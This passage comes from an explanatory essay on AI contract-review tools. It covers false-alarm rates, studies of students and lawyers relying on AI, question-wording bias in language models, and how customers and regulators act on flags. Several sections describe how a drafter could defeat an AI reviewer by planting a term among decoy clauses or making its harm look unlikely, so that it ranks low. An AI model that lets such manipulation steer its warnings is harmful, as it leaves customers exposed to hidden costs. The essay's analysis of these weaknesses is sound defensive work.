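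Catching every planted term would raise this figure only to 4.8%. Fewer false alarms help far more, and so does a higher base rate:

| Share of flagged contracts with a planted term | 20% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 contract in 100 has one | 3.4% | 12% | 41% |
| 1 contract in 10 has one | 28% | 61% | 89% |

At the original rates, a business that signs 50 contracts a year would get about ten flags a year. There is a 50% chance that all of its first 20 flags, two years' worth, would be false. According to automation research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid, so the owner may have stopped reading the reports by the time a real warning arrives.

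If the planted term would cost the customer 3,845, like the price floor in the renewal contract, a flag that is right 3.4% of the time is worth about 131. Checking it is not worthwhile if a lawyer would charge more than that. With a 5% false alarm rate, the flag would be worth about 476. These figures slightly understate the value of checking, because a contract with no planted term may still contain an accidental one-sided term worth finding.

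Court files provide a real example of rare defects. When a debt collector sues and the debtor doesn't respond, the court can rule for the collector by default after its staff check the papers. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had 66 law students check such files from Los Angeles, some with an AI assistant. One requirement was proof of who had owned the debt since the original lender wrote it off. Only six of the 204 reviews in each group involved a file that failed this requirement.

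The students caught three of the six with or without the AI assistant. The published precision figures imply that the assistant halved their false alarms, from 22 to 11. The assisted students wrongly flagged less than 6% of the files that had nothing wrong with them, but about four in five of their flags were still wrong.

The assistant helped more when the students could compare two documents. In some files, the collector had asked for more money in the final request than in the original complaint. Students caught 11 of 18 such files without the assistant and 17 of 18 with it.

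### Twenty-three correct flags

Even a reviewer that never raised a false alarm could bury a planted term among correct warnings. Ruggeri and colleagues collected 100 online contracts containing 2,346 potentially or clearly unfair sentences, or about 23 per contract. The average contract had about six clauses limiting the provider's liability, four on termination, three on changes to the terms, two on deleting content and one on arbitration. The rest presumably belong to the three easier categories that the researchers left out of their experiments.

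A perfect unfairness detector would list a planted term with these 23 others. A customer who read five of the 24 at random would have a 21% chance of seeing it. The other flags would rarely help the customer choose a different provider, because 98 of the 100 contracts limited liability in one of these ways and 97 let the provider change the terms or the service.

A supplier could also lengthen the reviewer's list of warnings on purpose. If it put ten obviously one-sided clauses in its first draft, the customer's reviewer would flag them all, and the supplier could give them up one by one while keeping the planted term.

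### Ranking flags by what they would cost

One remedy is to sort the flags by expected cost, which is the chance that a clause will hurt this customer multiplied by the loss if it does.

Take the renewal contract, with inflation at 2%. Suppose the customer has a 20% chance of missing the notice window, and a 10% chance of closing its office six months into the renewal. If it misses the window and stays open, the price floor costs it an extra 3,845. If it misses the window and closes, it wastes about 29,661. The average loss after missing the window is therefore

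90% × 3,845 + 10% × 29,661 = 6,427.

The table compares this with some other clauses the contract might contain. The chances, and the losses in the other rows, are invented.

| Flag | Chance of harm | Loss if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year renewal with the price floor | 20% | 6,427 | 1,285 |
| Limit on the supplier's liability | 1% | 20,000 | 200 |
| Supplier may leave on 30 days' notice | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |
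| Disputes go to a distant court | 1% | 5,000 | 50 |
| Interest on late payments | 10% | 50 | 5 |

The renewal ranks first by a wide margin, though a lawyer looking for unfair clauses might worry more about the liability limit. The reviewer gets this ranking only if it scores the renewal and the price floor together. With a one-year renewal, the floor would add only 600 for a customer that missed the window, an expected cost of 120, and would rank below the liability limit.

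The ranking also depends on guesses that a drafter can influence. A reviewer that estimated only a 2% chance of the customer missing the window would put the expected cost at 129, which also ranks below the liability limit. A drafter planting a term will probably make the harm depend on something that looks unlikely, because that lowers the term's ranking. The customer should ask to see the chance and the loss separately, because it probably knows better than the reviewer how often it misses deadlines.

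### How the wording of the question changes the answer

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement a question contains, a tendency called acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for it on legal texts in English, German and Polish. One wording of each question offered two answers, such as "void" or "valid", and the others asked for a yes or no.

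In English, the models did not lean towards agreeing. They leaned towards the word "no", and four of the five did so even when the question was "Do you disagree?", where "no" means the opposite. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, but the wording still changed the answers a great deal. These are GPT-4o's results on 755 clauses from German consumer contracts, 37 of which annotators had marked as potentially void:

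| Question (translated) | Clauses flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| How would you assess this clause? (void or valid) | 132 | 13 |
| Is the clause void? | 283 | 19 |
| Do you agree that the clause is void? | 234 | 16 |
| Don't you agree that the clause is void? | 205 | 18 |

Asking directly whether the clause was void found six more void clauses but raised 145 more false alarms. The direct question had the opposite effect on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which raised 34 flags, down from 444 with the two-answer question. So there is no simple correction a customer could apply.

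On the Polish task, GPT-4o flagged 1,082 of 3,453 clauses when asked whether the clause was abusive, and 2,160 when asked "Don't you agree that this clause is abusive?" With both wordings, it flagged a larger share of the safe clauses than of the abusive ones, which suggests a fault in the prompts or the labels. Its accuracy on this task therefore means little, but the number of flags still doubled with the second wording.

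A neutral question names every possible answer without hinting at the right one, such as "Does this clause favour the supplier, favour the customer, or neither?" The "neither" option matters because the other answers may not fit every clause. In one English task, GPT-4o had to label each clause "cap" or "uncapped" based on how it treated liability. It answered "cap" for 1,226 of 1,246 clauses, though only half contained a cap, probably because "uncapped" was a poor description of a clause about something else. It did better with a plain yes-or-no question.

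The models in this study are all old now and had to answer in one word, and Braun tried only one version of each wording. Newer models that can reason before answering probably vary less. A customer can also avoid the problem by asking for a fact instead of a verdict, because a question like "What would we owe if we forgot to give notice?" has no "yes" or "no" for the model to favor.

### Do people check what the reviewer tells them?

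A customer with an AI reviewer can act on a wrong flag, or can miss a problem because the reviewer didn't flag it. Missing a problem is the bigger danger with planted terms. Suppose a drafter has found a kind of clause that the reviewer catches 20% of the time and the customer, reading alone, would catch 30% of the time. If both read the contract and their misses are independent, they catch 44%. If the customer relies on the reviewer and stops reading, the detection rate falls to 20%, which is worse than having no reviewer.

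The court-file experiment is fairly encouraging. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster than students without it. Those with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some where students working alone had got the answer right. Worledge and colleagues had designed the assistant to make checking easy by linking each recommendation to a highlighted passage in the file. The students also had ten minutes per file, while the court's own staff average about four.

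People check less when checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or if they already liked AI. Checking a contract flag can mean reading three clauses on different pages and doing a sum. Checking that the reviewer has missed nothing means reading the whole contract, which is what the customer wanted to avoid.

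Many lawyers seem to accept some errors from AI. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports on a survey of 72 lawyers who use AI for legal work. Of these, 55% were comfortable with accuracy below 90%, and only 6% required 100%. Asked what would make them use AI more, 35% chose easier checking of its output and 21% chose better accuracy. Accepting some errors is reasonable in a first draft that a lawyer will read anyway, but riskier in an AI review that replaces the lawyer's own reading.

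Lawyers may learn caution from experience, but planted terms give them few chances to. In a survey of 380 Indian law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), those who had come across invented legal citations reported checking AI output more often. An invented citation is easy to discover because the case doesn't exist, but a customer whose reviewer missed a planted term may not find out for years, if ever, so has no reason to become more careful.

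AI advice can also make good work worse. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial in which about 100 law students revised their own legal memos with AI. Weak memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. Similarly, a customer who was rightly uneasy about the renewal clause might drop the objection after reading a reassuring report.

Deciding before looking at the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. A customer could read the price, renewal and exit clauses, note any worries, and only then open the AI's report. The form of the report matters too. In an experiment by Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues with 206 law students, reported in *Building a Better Lawyer*, AI highlighting in legal complaints cut task time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Worledge and colleagues recount that AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.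 So flags marked in the contract are probably more useful than a separate summary, although highlighting clauses won't explain how they work together.

### What people do when they find the clause

Some customers learn about a term only when it costs them money. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) ran four studies on whether people fight a contract term when they discover that it contradicts what the seller told them.

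In their main story, based on a real case, a man buys a car on a payment plan. The salesperson promises no fees, but the contract, which the man signs without reading, charges $2.99 for every payment. In the first study, 84% of laypeople thought a court would make him pay the fee, compared with 51% of law students and lawyers from Harvard and Yale. Yet only 32% of the laypeople thought that would be fair.

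The second study asked 100 people what they would do in his place. The salesperson told the same lie in both versions, but the contract disclosed the fee in only one. When it did, 73% said they would just accept the fee and 10% mentioned legal action. When it didn't, 15% said they would accept the fee and 57% mentioned legal action.

In the third study, 151 people read about three purchases. If the fee was in the contract, they considered the buyer about equally bound to pay it whether or not the seller had lied. When the fee was in the contract and the seller hadn't lied, 63% to 67% of people said they would accept it. That case comes closest to a planted term, since a drafter can hide a clause without anyone telling a lie.

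The fourth study tested a remedy by telling some participants that the law might let the buyer out of the contract because of the seller's false statement. The share who said they would do something about the fee rose from 38% to 68%, and the share mentioning legal action rose from 15% to 52%. All these answers are about imaginary purchases, and Furth-Matzkin and Sommers suspect that real customers would do even less than they say.

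An AI reviewer may therefore need to do more than quote the clause. A customer who complains about a fee and is told "clause 14 allows this" learns roughly what the people in the second study learned from the contract, and most of those people gave up. The reviewer should also tell the customer if the clause might not be enforceable, and what to do about it.

People are also quick to blame whoever didn't read. In *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) told 100 people about Kevin, who activates a credit card without reading the contract and then discovers a $5 fee for paying his bill online. Some first read that the contract had two pages, and others that it had 15. In the two-page group, 76% thought it was reasonable to expect Kevin to read it, compared with 34% in the 15-page group. But 86% of the two-page group and 82% of the 15-page group thought he had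 consented to the fee, and the groups blamed him about equally. Most people also wanted a ban on such hidden fees, so they didn't think the company had behaved well.

If people blame Kevin for not reading 15 pages that they don't expect anyone to read, they will probably also blame a customer who overlooked one of 24 flags in an AI report. Nobody seems to have tested this. If courts took the same view, a long list of warnings could leave a customer worse off than no warnings, and a supplier might want to provide such a list for that reason.

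### When the customer cannot negotiate

Most consumers, and many small businesses, can only accept a contract as written or refuse it. A warning still helps them if a competitor offers something better. The customer can add the expected 1,285 to the price of the renewal contract and compare the total with other offers. If enough customers did this, the supplier would have a reason to drop the term, which is the informed-minority argument.

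A customer who has to sign can sometimes still avoid the harm. For the renewal contract, a calendar reminder might cut the chance of missing the window from 20% to 2%, which would lower the expected cost from 1,285 to 129. For this to work, the warning has to include the date; "automatic renewal may be unfair" is not enough. With other terms, such as one that names a distant court, a warning is worth very little to someone who must sign anyway, because there is nothing they can do about the term.

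The best reply to this objection is that regulators and consumer groups can use one finding to help everyone who has signed the same contract. The marketing company Vertrue sold club memberships by phone with a "free trial", while the fine print let it keep charging people who didn't cancel in time. An Iowa case ended with an order to repay nearly $30 million to more than 500,000 consumers. That is about $60 each, which hardly anyone would sue over alone. In the real case behind the car-loan story, the company refunded $1.5 million and waived another $1 million in fees.

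Sharing the work also makes false alarms much more affordable. At the rates in the first example, someone has to check about 29 flagged contracts to find one planted term. At 1,000 per check, that costs about 29,300, far more than the 3,845 a single customer stands to lose. For a regulator looking at a contract like the one JJ Richards used with at least 26,000 customers, the same total is about 1.13 per customer. A regulator can also raise the base rate by starting with industries that have a bad record.

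But Vertrue had been doing this for more than two decades before the order. As Furth-Matzkin and Sommers point out, public enforcement often depends on complaints, and people who blame themselves for not reading don't complain. A regulator with an AI reviewer could search published contracts without waiting for complaints. Ruggeri and colleagues hope that tools like theirs will help consumer organisations do the same, since they can bring cases but can't afford to pursue every unlawful practice. Finding unfair terms faster won't pay for more lawsuits, though, and the average online contract has 23 potentially unfair sentences, so consumer organisations already have more targets than they can pursue.

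Little of this helps a company that signs a contract written only for it, so a warning is useful mainly before signing, when the company can still ask for a change or walk away.
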